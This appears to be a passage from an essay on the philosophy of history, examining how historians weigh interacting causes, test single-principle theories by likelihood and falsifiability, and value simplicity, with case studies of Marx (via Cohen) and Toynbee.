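Lewontin and Northcott disagree less than they seem to. Lewontin thought it impossible to assign quantities to the interacting causes of a single event, and Northcott thinks interaction is no special obstacle. But Northcott measures each cause by what would have happened without it, and he accepts that the results need not add up to the total. A historian can therefore say that the rise in threat made a difference of 9 units, but not that it was responsible for nine elevenths of the growth. Single-principle theorists usually want the second kind of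 claim, because it limits what is left for other causes, in this case to two elevenths.

Lewontin also criticised the use of analysis of variance, a statistical technique that divides the variation in a population among different factors, to measure the importance of causes, and Northcott extends this criticism. In the example, if every state in a region faces a threat of 4, all the differences in size between them come from surplus, so the technique attributes none of the variation to threat. Yet if the threat fell to 1, every state would shrink by three quarters. A factor can therefore have a large effect on every society even when it explains none of the differences between them.

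### The fall of Rome

In 1984 the German historian Alexander Demandt published a list of 210 causes that writers had proposed for the fall of Rome. The list includes Christianity, civil war, lead poisoning, and both centralisation and decentralisation. Some of the proposals are surely wrong and many overlap, but a good number can be true together because they answer different questions.

Mackie illustrated this with influenza. A virus may be the right answer to what causes influenza in human beings, but explaining why only some of the people exposed to it fall ill requires a different answer, perhaps about immunity. Northcott uses the example of Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than shops, but not why he robbed anything at all.

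One question about Rome is why the Western Empire collapsed in the fifth century after recovering from invasions, plague and decades of civil war in the third. Slavery and uncertain rules of succession were already old problems in the third century, so they do not explain the timing unless something later made them worse. The arrival of the Huns is a better candidate, since it drove other peoples across the frontier from the 370s. So is the Vandals' capture of Carthage in 439, which deprived the western government of some of its richest tax revenue.

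Another question is why the West fell and the East did not. The eastern half of the empire was at least as Christian as the western half and lasted almost a thousand years longer, so Christianity alone is a poor answer. Geography is a better one, because the straits and the walls of Constantinople protected the rich provinces of Asia Minor and Egypt from invaders who had crossed the Danube, while the West had less revenue and a long frontier to defend. Christianity might still have done more harm in a poorer state, but then the West's poverty would be part of the explanation too. If the question is only why Rome did not last for ever, almost any cause on Demandt's list could be the answer.

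Day (2002), in *Competing Explanations*, compared eight explanations of the French Revolution and also concluded that contrasts help show when explanations really compete. Once historians agree on what they are explaining, the more important cause is the one that made more difference to it. Which cause did so is a factual question even if the evidence is poor, so Day does not think importance is a matter of taste.

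Historians have used other tests of importance that work less well. A. H. M. Jones, a historian of the later Roman Empire, argued that the barbarian invasions were the main cause of its fall because they had partly caused its internal decay. Northcott replies that an earlier cause in a chain is not necessarily a stronger one. If invasions ruined the tax system and the lack of taxes then brought down the government, its fall may have depended equally on the invasions and the lack of taxes.

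Two causes can both be necessary without being equally important. E. L. White, another writer on Rome, thought that if mosquitoes were as necessary to its fall as Christians, neither was more important, but a necessary cause can be weak. In an example Northcott takes from the political scientist Gary Goertz, a social revolution requires the state to break down, but only 3 of 16 breakdowns lead to one. A breakdown therefore raises the probability of revolution from zero to about 19 per cent. A factor that raised it from 10 to 90 per cent would matter much more, even though revolutions sometimes happened without it.

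### The case for one ultimate cause

Engels gave one Marxist reply to the idea that history has many causes of equal standing. He wrote in an 1890 letter to Joseph Bloch that production decides in the last instance. He also compared history to a parallelogram of forces, in which countless individual wills pull in different directions and produce a result that nobody intended. Like Mill's example of an object pushed north and east, this comparison assumes that the causes add. If economic and political causes interact, the comparison gives no reason to think that either has its own share of the result.

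Northcott's work suggests a clearer meaning for "in the last instance". Suppose that rising middle-class wealth strengthens belief in political rights, and that this belief leads to democratic reform. Over a few years, a change in ideas would affect the chances of reform more than a change in wealth, which acts more slowly. But if ideas depend on wealth and not the reverse, a change in ideas alone would eventually fade, so wealth would matter more over several decades.

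This is probably the best version of Engels's claim that does not require a theory as elaborate as G. A. Cohen's later defence of Marx. Its weakness is that it assumes influence runs one way. Engels himself said that ideas and politics act back on the economy. If those effects last, the economy loses its special position. Even if influence runs one way, Northcott sees no general sense in which economics is more important than ideology. Which matters more still depends on the period one asks about.

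Another Marxist argument is that economic structure determines which choices are open to a government. For example, capitalists can threaten to stop investing if a government becomes too radical. Northcott imagines a minister with thirty possible policies, five of them radical, and supposes that this threat rules out those five. The threat explains why the government did not adopt a radical policy, but we have to look at the minister to explain why it chose a particular policy from the other twenty-five. Calling the threat the real cause assumes that the only question that matters is why the policy was not radical.

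Georgi Plekhanov, who introduced Marxism to Russia, had a more radical reply. In the 1890s he argued that separate historical "factors" do not exist. People living in society produce goods, make laws and hold beliefs, and scholars divide this single process into economics, law and religion to study it. They then mistake these abstractions for independent forces. Plekhanov thought that a unified view of society would replace the theory of factors, much as physicists had come to treat heat, light and motion as forms of energy.

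Plekhanov was right that the boundaries are partly artificial. A medieval monastery was both a religious institution and a landlord, and no fact determines how much of its influence was economic. But this also counts against his own theory, because if the economic factor is an abstraction, nobody can rank it above the others, yet he explained the whole process by the state of the productive forces. His comparison with energy also sets a standard that he did not meet, since physicists measured how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces, while no Marxist has found a similar conversion rate between production and law.

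Max Weber gave the best-known reply to the Marxists in a 1904 essay on objectivity in social science. He wanted more research on economic causes but rejected the economic interpretation of history as a universal formula. He complained that its defenders protected it either by dismissing whatever economics failed to explain as an insignificant accident, or by stretching the word "economic" to cover nearly everything. The first complaint applies to Engels's claim in his letter that economic necessity prevails through a host of accidents.

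In *Explaining large historical change*, a post on the Understanding Society blog, the philosopher Daniel Little quotes Weber's view that all analysis of social life depends on "one-sided" viewpoints, which guide what scholars select. Historians therefore need not consider every cause at once, and an economic history of the Reformation and a religious history of capitalism are both legitimate. Historians go wrong when they treat their choice of viewpoint as a discovery about which cause was most important.

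In *The Sources of Social Power*, whose first volume appeared in 1986, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished ideological, economic, military and political power and denied that any of them has ultimate primacy. He did rank them within periods, arguing that economic and military power mattered most in the West in the eighteenth century, and economic and political power in the nineteenth. A Marxist could point out that economic power appears in both pairs, but Mann also gave Christianity a large role in holding medieval Europe together. His denial covers as much of history as the claim it opposes, so it needs as much evidence. Unlike Plekhanov, though, he allowed that the most important kinds of power could change from one period to another.

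### When a ranking makes sense

The main cause is easy to identify when an outcome had only one cause worth mentioning. Gänger and Osterhammel (2024), in *Explanation*, observe that historians generally try to avoid single-cause explanations, but that a volcano alone destroyed Pompeii. They contrast this with the end of the Western Roman Empire, which needs a more complex explanation.

Historians can also rank causes whose effects add, if they can estimate each effect separately. They can sometimes rank causes that interact too, because one may get the larger share however they divide the credit. Suppose that surplus rises only from 1 to 1.1 while threat rises from 1 to 10, so the state grows from 1 to 11. Threat gets credit for 9.9 of the 10 units of growth if surplus changes first, and for 9 if threat changes first. Its exact share is still undefined, but threat is clearly the main cause.

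In other cases a ranking makes sense only if historians say what they are comparing. Nobody can support or refute "economics matters more than religion" until somebody specifies the outcome, the period and the alternatives. Historians could test a more specific claim, such as "the loss of African taxes did more than Christianity to bring down the West rather than the East". Even then, they have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, often from a few imperfect comparisons. Northcott admits this is difficult but thinks rough estimates are sometimes possible.

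For one factor to matter most throughout history, it would have to outweigh the others for many outcomes and in many periods, under any reasonable choice of comparison. This is logically possible, but a theorist cannot establish it by showing that the factor was necessary, came first or was present everywhere, because a weak cause can meet all three conditions.

People also single out causes for practical reasons. In *Causal Laws and Causal Analysis*, the philosopher William Dray discusses R. G. Collingwood's idea that the cause of a thing can be the "handle" by which we control it. Dray's example is Florence Nightingale, who could have cleaned hospitals, watched the death rate fall, and discovered that dirt causes disease, even if she knew nothing about germs. A health minister might reasonably call dirt the main cause of hospital deaths because hospitals can clean it up. But a minister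 with a vaccine would have a different handle, and the patients' weak immunity might contribute just as much to the deaths even if neither minister could change it.

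## Theories that fit every outcome, and the case for simple models

A good fit with the past is evidence for a theory only if the theory could have fitted badly, so a theory that fits everything known about the past may be less well supported than it looks. For example, a country's deep economic crisis might end in a revolution, a reforming government, a military takeover or no change of regime. A flexible theory that is equally compatible with all four outcomes gives each a probability of 0.25. A sharp theory gives revolution 0.7 and each of the other outcomes 0.1.

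A theory's likelihood is the probability it assigned to what actually happened. Dividing one theory's likelihood by another's gives the factor by which the evidence should change the odds between them. A revolution multiplies the odds in favour of the sharp theory by 0.7/0.25, or 2.8, while any other outcome divides them by 0.25/0.1, or 2.5. Someone who first thought the two theories equally probable should give the sharp one a probability of about 74 per cent after a revolution and 29 per cent after any other outcome.

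One crisis is weak evidence, but the factors multiply across crises. If the sharp theory is right, about seven crises in ten will end in revolution, and that result would favour it over the flexible theory by about 86 to 1. If all four outcomes are equally common, eight crises will typically include two revolutions, which would favour the flexible theory by about 31 to 1. But someone with no theory would also give each outcome a probability of 0.25, so no outcome can count for or against the flexible theory when it is compared with having no theory.

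Equal probabilities are sometimes correct. "This die is fair" is a good theory because it implies that about a sixth of a long run of throws will be sixes. But a theory of history that fits everything usually has no such implications, even for long runs.

### Choosing the version after the event

Hardly anyone defends a theory by saying that it gave each of four outcomes a probability of 0.25. After a revolution, its defenders say the theory led them to expect one, and after a military takeover, they say the same about the takeover. They can't be right each time, because the four probabilities have to add up to 1.

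The theory usually has several versions. In one, a crisis turns the workers against the government. In another, it frightens the middle class into supporting a general. Suppose there are four versions, and each assigns a probability of 0.7 to a different outcome and 0.1 to each of the other three. If nothing in the theory determines which version applies to a given country, the theory as a whole gives revolution the average of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which is 0.25. After a revolution, its defenders pick the version that fits and credit the theory with 0.7. This accommodation overstates the theory's likelihood by a factor of 2.8.

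Accommodation is still useful if the theorist has to apply the same version of the theory to every country. After one revolution, the version that favours revolution gets a weight of 0.7 and the others get 0.1 each, so the theory gives a second revolution a probability of 0.52. The first case has changed the prediction, and the next case can count against it. If the theorist can choose a new version for every country, the probability stays at 0.25 no matter how many cases have been observed.

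### Refutations and rescues

Popper encountered this problem as a young man in Vienna. In *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories* (1962), an extract from *Conjectures and Refutations*, he recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this experience had now presumably become thousand-and-one-fold.

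Popper imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save a child. Adler could say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove themselves, the first by daring to commit a crime and the second by daring to attempt the rescue. Popper thought Marxists read the newspaper in much the same way, finding confirmation of their theory on every page.

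If feelings of inferiority make the two acts equally likely, neither act is evidence for Adler's theory. The theory might still be testable in another way, because it implies that both men felt inferior beforehand, and a psychologist could in principle look for such feelings before anyone acts. A critic who calls a theory empty should therefore say what it fails to predict.

Einstein's theory of gravitation impressed Popper because it made a risky prediction, that stars close to the sun would appear shifted away from it during an eclipse. The astronomer Arthur Eddington's expedition found the shift in 1919, but its absence would have refuted the theory. Popper admits in a footnote that classical physics, with a certain assumption about light, predicts about half the shift, so the test depended on the shift's size as well as its existence. From such cases he drew his criterion of falsifiability,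 which holds that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it. He also held that a theory is better the more it rules out.

A refutation is the extreme case of a low likelihood, where a theory gave an outcome a probability of zero and the outcome happened. Popper would have objected to this description, because he denied that evidence makes theories probable. But most theories of history describe tendencies, so likelihoods suit them better than refutation does. One peaceful reform lowers the odds of the sharp theory of economic crises without ruling it out, and a long run of peaceful reforms would lower them enough to reject it.

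Popper also noticed that admirers of a refuted theory can always rescue it with an extra assumption, and he thought that doing so lowered the theory's scientific status. That judgment is too harsh as a general rule. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They worked out where the planet should be, and observers found Neptune there in 1846. Urbain Le Verrier, one of those astronomers, later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the oddity.

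The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to separate good rescues of a theory from bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* calls the result a radical revision of Popper's criterion. Lakatos judged whole research programmes, in which scientists protect a core of central principles by adjusting the assumptions around it. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and some of these predictions prove correct. It is degenerating if the adjustments only catch up with known facts. According to LSE's *Science and Pseudoscience overview and transcript*, which introduces a talk he gave in 1973, Lakatos thought that all theories face "an ocean of counterexamples", so counterexamples alone cannot discredit one. He thought good theories differ from bad ones by predicting striking new facts, such as the return of Halley's comet.

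Lakatos's criterion suits single-principle theories well because it allows them exceptions and depends on how their defenders respond to those exceptions. But a degenerating programme can recover, and Lakatos set no deadline for recovery, so his criterion is better for describing a theory's record than for deciding when to abandon it.

A theory that can explain any outcome will also explain false reports. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, gives an example in *Your Strength as a Rationalist*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Someone in a chatroom said that a friend had called an ambulance for chest pains, and that the paramedics had told the friend it was nothing and left. The story puzzled Yudkowsky, who believed that paramedics always take such patients to hospital, but he explained it away by assuming the paramedics knew the pains were harmless. The friend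 had made the story up. Yudkowsky concludes, "If you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge." Historians work with forged charters and boastful chronicles, so they have a practical reason to want theories that some reports would contradict.

### The cost of scope

Broad theories run a different risk, because a theory that makes many claims can be plausible on each of them and still very probably be wrong on at least one. If a theory's claims about human nature, the past and the future each have a probability of 0.7 and are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. With ten such claims, it falls below 0.03.

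Defenders can fairly reply that claims derived from one mechanism are not independent. If the mechanism has a 0.7 probability of being correct, and the three claims are true exactly when it is, the probability that all three are true is also 0.7.

Most theories of history fall somewhere in between. Suppose the mechanism has a 0.6 probability of being real, and each of the three claims has a probability of 0.9 if it is real and 0.4 if it is not. Each claim alone still has a probability of 0.7, but the probability that all three are true is now about 0.46. The common mechanism makes the broad theory a good deal more credible than the 0.34 we get by multiplying the three separate probabilities.

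But the same connection means that a failed claim counts against the others. In this example, learning that one claim is true raises the probability of each of the others from 0.7 to about 0.79, and learning that one is false lowers it to 0.5. A theorist who treats every success as support for the whole system, but every failure as a problem for one claim alone, is assuming that the claims are connected when they succeed and independent when they fail.

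The reply also depends on how closely the claims follow from the mechanism. Girard's theory, for instance, requires that copied desires produce rivalry and that rivalry end in the choice of a scapegoat. Someone could accept that people copy one another's desires but doubt both later steps.

### Unification as a virtue

Some philosophers think that explanation consists of deriving many things from one mechanism. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that we understand the world better when we reduce the number of facts we have to accept without explanation. Newton's laws did this for the motions of planets, tides and falling bodies. If Friedman is right, the wish for a single principle of history is a reasonable scientific ambition, and critics should not dismiss it as a craving for easy answers.

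Kitcher (1989), in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*, developed the idea by counting patterns of argument instead of facts. A pattern is an argument with blanks and rules for filling them. For example, "organisms with two copies of A develop P" becomes a claim about sickle-cell anaemia when a biologist replaces A with the sickle-cell gene and P with the disease. In Kitcher's account, the best set of explanations derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns.

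One of his examples shows why leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Over a century, the hospitals in a city record about 1.04 boys for every girl. A complete causal history of this ratio would cover an enormous number of conceptions and pregnancies, but would be less helpful than knowing that natural selection tends to produce equal numbers of men and women at reproductive age, and that more boys than girls die before that age. Historians can likewise be right to leave out individuals when they explain a broad pattern.

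Kitcher saw that counting conclusions and patterns was not enough, because the single pattern "God willed it, and whatever God wills happens" yields any event, whether or not it took place. He therefore added a third requirement, stringency, which is greater the harder it is for an argument to fit the pattern. In *Explanatory Unification* (1981) he had also proposed a test, by which a unification is spurious if its pattern can yield any sentence once the rules for filling the blanks are dropped. "It served the ruling class, and whatever serves the ruling class happens" fails this test because any event can go in the blank. A pattern that leads from unpaid soldiers and a disputed succession to civil war passes because it can yield only civil wars.

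Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, shows that the test excludes some good explanations. We can explain why a rose is red by saying that John planted it and that John plants only red roses, but the test rejects this explanation because its bare logical form would yield any conclusion. The test also lets through some worthless patterns, such as one that derives "the sun is bigger than the moon" from itself, because that pattern can only yield sentences about things bigger than the moon. Gijsbers prefers the account of unification by the philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert. They count each new hypothesis against a theory and each observation it derives in its favor, so a hypothesis that covers only one observation reduces unification.

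Even real unification does not establish what causes what. Gijsbers uses the standard example of a flagpole. We can calculate its height from its shadow as easily as its shadow from its height, but only the height explains the shadow. Similarly, a close link between wealth and democracy would let us infer either one from the other, but we would still need to find out which produces which.

### When simple models predict better

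Statisticians have a separate argument for simplicity, and it seems to favour single-principle theories. A model's expected error has three parts:

Total error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose many researchers each receive a different sample from the same world and fit the same kind of model to it. Bias is the distance between the average of their models and the truth. Variance is how much their models differ from one another because their samples differ. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model can predict. A simple model often has high bias because it cannot capture the whole pattern. A complicated model can have low bias but high variance, because it fits the chance features of its sample as well as the pattern.

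In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) use London's daily temperatures in 2000 to illustrate how a simple model can predict better than a complex one. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to random samples of 30 days and used them to predict the other days. More complex curves fitted the samples better, but predictions were best with a fairly simple curve of degree 4 and got worse as complexity increased further. They also invented a place whose true temperature pattern was a curve of degree 3. A curve of degree 2 predicted temperatures there better than a curve of degree 10, even though only the degree 10 curve could match the true pattern.

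Whether a simple or a complicated model predicts better depends on the amount of data. Suppose a simple model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1, and a complicated one has no bias and a variance of 9. Leaving noise aside, their expected squared errors are 5 and 9, so the simple model predicts better. Four times as much data would cut the variances to about a quarter but would not remove the simple model's bias. The errors would then be about 4.25 and 2.25, and the complicated model would predict better.

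Simple rules often predict better on real data too. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a rule for guessing which of two cities is larger. It checks clues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league, in order of reliability and stops at the first one on which the cities differ. Across 20 data sets on various subjects, this rule predicted better than multiple regression, a standard statistical method, even though it used an average of 2.4 clues and regression used 7.7.

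*The bias bias* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2015) reports a similar result from retailing, in a test of ways to predict which customers will buy again. Managers used a rule of thumb that anyone who had bought nothing for a certain period, such as nine months, would not buy again. The rule was right for 83 per cent of clothing customers, against 75 per cent for a sophisticated probability model. It was also more accurate for airline customers, by 77 to 74 per cent, and the two tied at 77 per cent for music customers.

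Historians often work in conditions that favour simple methods. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that counting the clues on each side, without weighting them, tends to succeed when the outcome is hard to predict, when there are ten or fewer cases per clue, and when the clues are correlated. Someone who studies thirty revolutions with eight possible causes has fewer than four cases per cause, and the causes will be correlated. An elaborate model of those revolutions would probably fit them closely but predict the next one badly.

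The broadest evidence comes from *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015), a review of 97 comparisons in 32 papers. Simple methods were more accurate than complex ones, or about as accurate, in 84 per cent of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had 27 per cent more error on average. Green and Armstrong call their assessments crude and do not claim the review was comprehensive. They also disagreed with one paper's interpretation of its neural network results, and neural networks have changed a great deal since 2015.

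Green and Armstrong call a forecast simple if the people who use it can understand how it works. They explicitly exclude the number of variables from this definition. One of their best examples is a model of American presidential elections that combined all 27 variables from nine earlier models and gave them equal weight. Its error was 48 per cent lower than that of the typical earlier model. The model is simple by their definition, even though a historian would call it an explanation with 27 causes.

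The rule about cities isn't a single-principle theory either, since it uses another clue when the first doesn't settle the answer. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that people do better with a collection of specialised rules than with one general-purpose tool, whose many adjustable parts would give it high variance. Their argument supports bold simplification for a particular problem, but counts against most attempts to explain everything at once.

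### The case against nuance

The sociologist Kieran Healy defends simplification on other grounds. In *Fuck Nuance* (Healy 2015, published in *Sociological Theory* in 2017), he objects to the habit of asking every theory to include more. Every theory has to leave things out, so anyone can always complain that reality is "more complicated than that." Healy compares theorists who give in to this complaint with researchers who keep adding variables to a regression because the explained variance keeps rising. He uses economics as an example of what boldness can achieve. Its very thin picture of human beings has produced powerful ideas that its critics in sociology find easy to mock.

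Healy describes three ways the demand for nuance goes wrong. Some scholars give up on theory and produce ever finer description. Some treat their feeling for the richness of life as a mark of superior taste. Others keep extending a conceptual framework until no evidence could contradict it.

That last habit also makes single-principle theories unfalsifiable, so Healy's argument protects a bold claim much better than one that its defenders have qualified until it fits every exception. He wants definite rules to limit what theorists can add, but he does not want theories to be as simple as possible. By that standard, a critic who objects that a theory leaves out a factor, such as culture, must show that the factor changes the outcome.

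Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Say Not "Complexity"*. When he asked a colleague how an AI might work out for itself how to solve a Rubik's Cube, the colleague began by saying that it would need "complexity". Yudkowsky replied that the word "doesn't concentrate your probability mass", meaning that it makes no answer more probable than any other. He accepts that the concept has legitimate uses, such as judging whether a hypothesis is too complicated for the evidence. But he and his colleague agreed to say "magic" whenever they did not understand a step, so that nobody would mistake the word for an explanation.

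This also applies to critics of single-principle theories. The claim that "the crisis had many interacting causes" is compatible with a revolution, a reform, a takeover and no change, so it too assigns each outcome a probability of 0.25.

### Which kind of simplicity is at fault

Brighton and Gigerenzer separate some meanings of "simple" that people often confuse. A model can be easy to explain, or it can be simple in the statistical sense, meaning it can fit only a narrow range of data. The two often go together, but not always. For example, a wave whose only adjustable feature is its frequency takes one line to write down, but if the frequency has no upper limit, the wave can pass close to almost any scatter of points within its height.

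Many single-principle theories resemble that wave. The principle fits in a sentence, but its defenders can adjust how it applies to each case, so the theory is extremely complex in the statistical sense. It has the high variance of an elaborate model, although it looks simple. A theory with ten causes and no rule for when each one matters has the same fault, even though it seems far more sophisticated.

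If the way a simple theory applies is fixed in advance, the only objection to it is the ordinary one that it may be wrong. It may also forecast better than a more realistic theory when there are few cases, but this would not show that history has one main cause. In Gigerenzer and Brighton's example of an invented town, a degree-2 curve predicted better than a degree-10 curve, even though the true pattern was a degree-3 curve.

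## Four theories of all history checked against the record

Marx, Toynbee, Girard and Fukuyama all made claims specific enough to be proved wrong. Each theory failed to fit some of the evidence, and its author or a later defender revised it in response. The revisions matter as much as the failures, because a theory can be saved from a counterexample either by improving it or by weakening its claims.

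### Marx: productive forces select the economy

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave Marx's theory its clearest form in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), relying heavily on Marx's 1859 preface. In his summary, quoted by the socialist site Left Voice, history is fundamentally the growth of people's power to produce, and a form of society rises or falls depending on whether it helps or hinders that growth.

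In Cohen's version, the productive forces are tools, raw materials, skills and technical knowledge. The relations of production settle who controls these things and who works for whom, and together they form the economic structure. Law and politics belong to a "superstructure" that rests on it. The theory has four steps:

1. People face scarcity, and they are rational and inventive enough to do something about it, so the productive forces tend to grow.
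2. At each level of technology, some economic structures favour further growth more than others, and those structures tend to prevail.
3. An economic structure needs laws and a state to hold it in place, so the laws and states that do this tend to prevail too.
4. When the forces outgrow the structure, it becomes a "fetter" on them, and class conflict replaces it.

For example, a factory owner needs workers who can leave the land and sell their labour. Serfdom prevents this, so the laws that uphold it come under pressure.

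An obvious difficulty is that capitalism itself speeds up technical progress. If the economic structure has such a large effect on the productive forces, it is hard to see why the forces should come first. Cohen, in *Forces and Relations of Production*, answers that historical materialism relies on functional explanations, which seem to explain a thing by its effects. An effect cannot bring about its own cause, but the fact that something would have a certain effect can help explain why it arises. Birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, and it was already true of their ancestors that lighter bones would help. In the same way, Cohen thought, it was already true of late medieval England that capitalist property would raise output, and this helps to explain why capitalist property took hold.

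Natural selection explains birds' light bones, because birds with lighter skeletons left more descendants, but economic structures do not reproduce. According to a review of his work in The New York Review of Books, the Norwegian theorist Jon Elster thought the claim made no sense as an explanation until somebody showed how people's economic and political choices brought the change about. Marx had not done so, and in Elster's view Cohen's reconstruction only revealed how implausible the thesis was. Elster also complained that Marxists adjusted the time scale to suit themselves. If a government acted against capitalists' immediate interests, they said it was protecting capitalism in the long run.

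Cohen replied that we can know that a feature exists because of its benefits before we know how the benefits produced it. Naturalists were in this position before Darwin. This is a fair point about explanation in general, but the naturalists had thousands of species whose bodies matched their habits, while Marxists have only a handful of economic structures. A match between structure and growth in so few cases could easily be luck.

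Other cases do not match the theory. In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner compared western and eastern Europe after the Black Death. Population had fallen sharply in both and farming methods were broadly similar, but western peasants largely escaped serfdom while lords east of the Elbe imposed it more harshly than before. Brenner, a Marxist, attributed the difference to how well peasants could resist their lords. A defender of Cohen can answer that productive power has to grow only for humanity as a whole, with different societies taking the lead at different times. That answer is consistent with Cohen's book, but it means we cannot use the theory to predict what will happen in a particular country, such as Poland.

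Marx wrote in the preface that no social order disappears before it has developed all the productive forces for which it has room. Socialist revolution, his best-known expectation, should therefore have come first in the most advanced economies. Instead it came in Russia in 1917 and China in 1949, where most people were peasants, and no leading industrial economy has had a lasting socialist revolution of its own. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci called his article welcoming the Bolsheviks' success "The Revolution Against *Capital*" because the revolution seemed to contradict Marx's most famous book.

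After the Soviet Union collapsed, Cohen made a good case that its fate was consistent with Marx's theory, since a country that tries socialism too early should fail to sustain it. He argued this in hindsight, but Georgi Plekhanov had drawn on Marx in 1917 to warn that Russia was not ready for socialism. That warning deserves some credit as a prediction, although an observer without Marx's theory might have predicted the same failure from Russia's poverty, its civil war or the difficulty of central planning.

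The answer does not explain why the rich countries stayed capitalist. To explain that, Cohen reconsidered what it means for capitalism to be a fetter. He argued that an economy might keep raising productivity and still use its productive powers badly, for instance by turning every improvement into more goods when people would be better off with more leisure. This may be true, but it is harder to check than the claim that capitalism has stopped developing technology, because whether capitalism wastes technology depends partly on what one thinks technology is for. People who agree that it does may also still not revolt.

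In the 1980s Cohen reduced the theory's scope as well. *Restricted and Inclusive Historical Materialism* (Knei-Paz, 1986) describes a reconstruction of Marx that "unrelentingly" gives primacy to the material foundations of social life. Cohen had come to doubt this primacy, and he distinguished two versions of historical materialism. The inclusive version explains the main developments in religion, culture and thought by material ones, while the restricted version explains them only so far as they affect production and the economic structure. One of his reasons was that Marx had neglected people's need for an identity, which religions and nations satisfy but economic progress does not.

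The restricted version is much easier to believe because it doesn't have to explain the doctrine of the Trinity or much of nationalism. But it is no longer a theory of all history, and it still includes the claim that the needs of production determine which economic structure prevails, which Brenner's evidence puts in doubt.

### Toynbee: challenge and response

Toynbee's *A Study of History* appeared in twelve volumes between 1934 and 1961. He thought historians had paid too much attention to nations, and took civilisations as his unit of study. He counted 21, five of them still living.

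In Arnold Toynbee's theory, a civilisation begins when people meet a challenge, such as a hard climate or a hostile neighbour. A creative minority finds a response and everyone else copies it. The civilisation grows as long as the minority keeps answering new challenges. When the minority fails, it becomes a ruling group that holds power by force, and the majority becomes an alienated "proletariat". A time of wars follows, then an empire that covers the whole civilisation. The empire brings a deceptive peace, during which a universal church forms. In the summary given by the Dutch historian Pieter Geyl in his February 1948 lecture *Systeem en geschiedenis* ("System and History"), decline alternates between "rout" and "rally" for three and a half beats, always ending on a rout, and no civilisation that has broken down can recover.

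This theory rules out civilisations that begin in easy conditions or break down because of foreign conquest, since Toynbee held that the cause of breakdown always lies within. The Incas are a difficult case for it, because Spanish soldiers and European diseases destroyed their state in the sixteenth century, and nothing in its earlier history obviously made this inevitable. Toynbee dealt with this by classifying the Inca Empire as a universal state, which in his scheme meant that Andean civilisation had broken down long before the Spaniards arrived. A defender of the theory could say the same of any large empire that foreigners conquer.

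Geyl debated Toynbee on BBC radio in January 1948. His main objection was that Toynbee called his method empirical but chose his cases from countless possible ones, and told each in a way that brought out the factor he wanted. Geyl's example was his own country, Holland, which Toynbee had presented as proof that hard countries stimulate achievement, because the Dutch had built a great society in their struggle against the sea. But according to Geyl, the low-lying coast became civilised later than the surrounding Dutch regions because of the water, and learned from those easier regions. Toynbee had also left out the coast's advantages, which were extremely fertile soil once the land was drained and an ideal location for overseas trade.

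A friend of Geyl's, an authority on China, had noticed the same thing there. Toynbee thought it significant that Chinese civilisation arose on the flood-prone Yellow River and not on the gentler Yangtze, but he forgot the loess, the rich and easily worked soil along the Yellow River's banks.

These examples show that the evidence for a law was worthless as Toynbee presented it, because a list of successes in hard places can't support a law unless we also know how many hard places produced no civilisation. Difficulty may still stimulate people, and Geyl thought that idea valuable. Toynbee partly saw the problem with his evidence, and allowed that a challenge could be too severe. He argued that Scandinavian settlers did well in Iceland but that Greenland was too much for them. This is plausible, but if we can tell that a challenge was of the right severity only because people met it, the law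 is true by definition. To test it, someone would have to rate the difficulty of many environments without knowing what had happened in them.

D. C. Somervell, who abridged *A Study of History*, was more careful than its author. He wrote in his editor's note that examples illustrated the argument and, so far as the material allowed, "proved" it (the inverted commas are his).

Toynbee did not have much of an answer at the time. In the radio debate he accused Geyl of holding a "nonsense view of history", as if the only alternative to his system were chaos. When Geyl pressed him about the choice of cases, he admitted a difficulty and said he had struggled with it as best he could. In another reply to Geyl, he said he had called the book a study of history and not a history. *Debating Toynbee after the Holocaust* (Ensel, 2022) describes this reply as brief and rather weak.

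The theory's forecast was also unclear. Toynbee suspected that the West had broken down during the religious wars of the sixteenth century, in which case it was doomed, but he allowed that a return to Christianity might save it. Geyl was astonished that anyone could be unsure, four centuries later, whether so momentous an event had happened. He also pointed out that Toynbee's system made no exception for a return to Christianity.

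Toynbee answered his critics most fully in the last volume, *Reconsiderations* (1961), where he went through their objections at length and with a frankness rare among grand theorists. Time's *Toynbee Revisited* reports that he now thought it a mistake to judge every civilisation by the model of ancient Greece and Rome, and that he admitted neglecting other keys "where the Hellenic key has not fitted the lock". He revised his list of civilisations, merging three he had previously treated as distinct. He had also once explained the higher religions as products of encounters between civilisations, but now regarded them as the foundation of civilisations.

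Toynbee kept looking for a pattern. Mitsuda's *A Consideration for the Historical View of the Chinese Civilization* describes how he added a Chinese model to the Greek one and later combined the two. A second model helps if there is a rule for which societies it applies to. Otherwise it gives the theorist another way to fit each case. The encyclopedia article *Toynbee, Arnold Joseph (1889–1975)* makes a more basic criticism, that he still had not explained what makes something one civilisation and not two. His count of civilisations and his dates for their births and breakdowns depended on this distinction.

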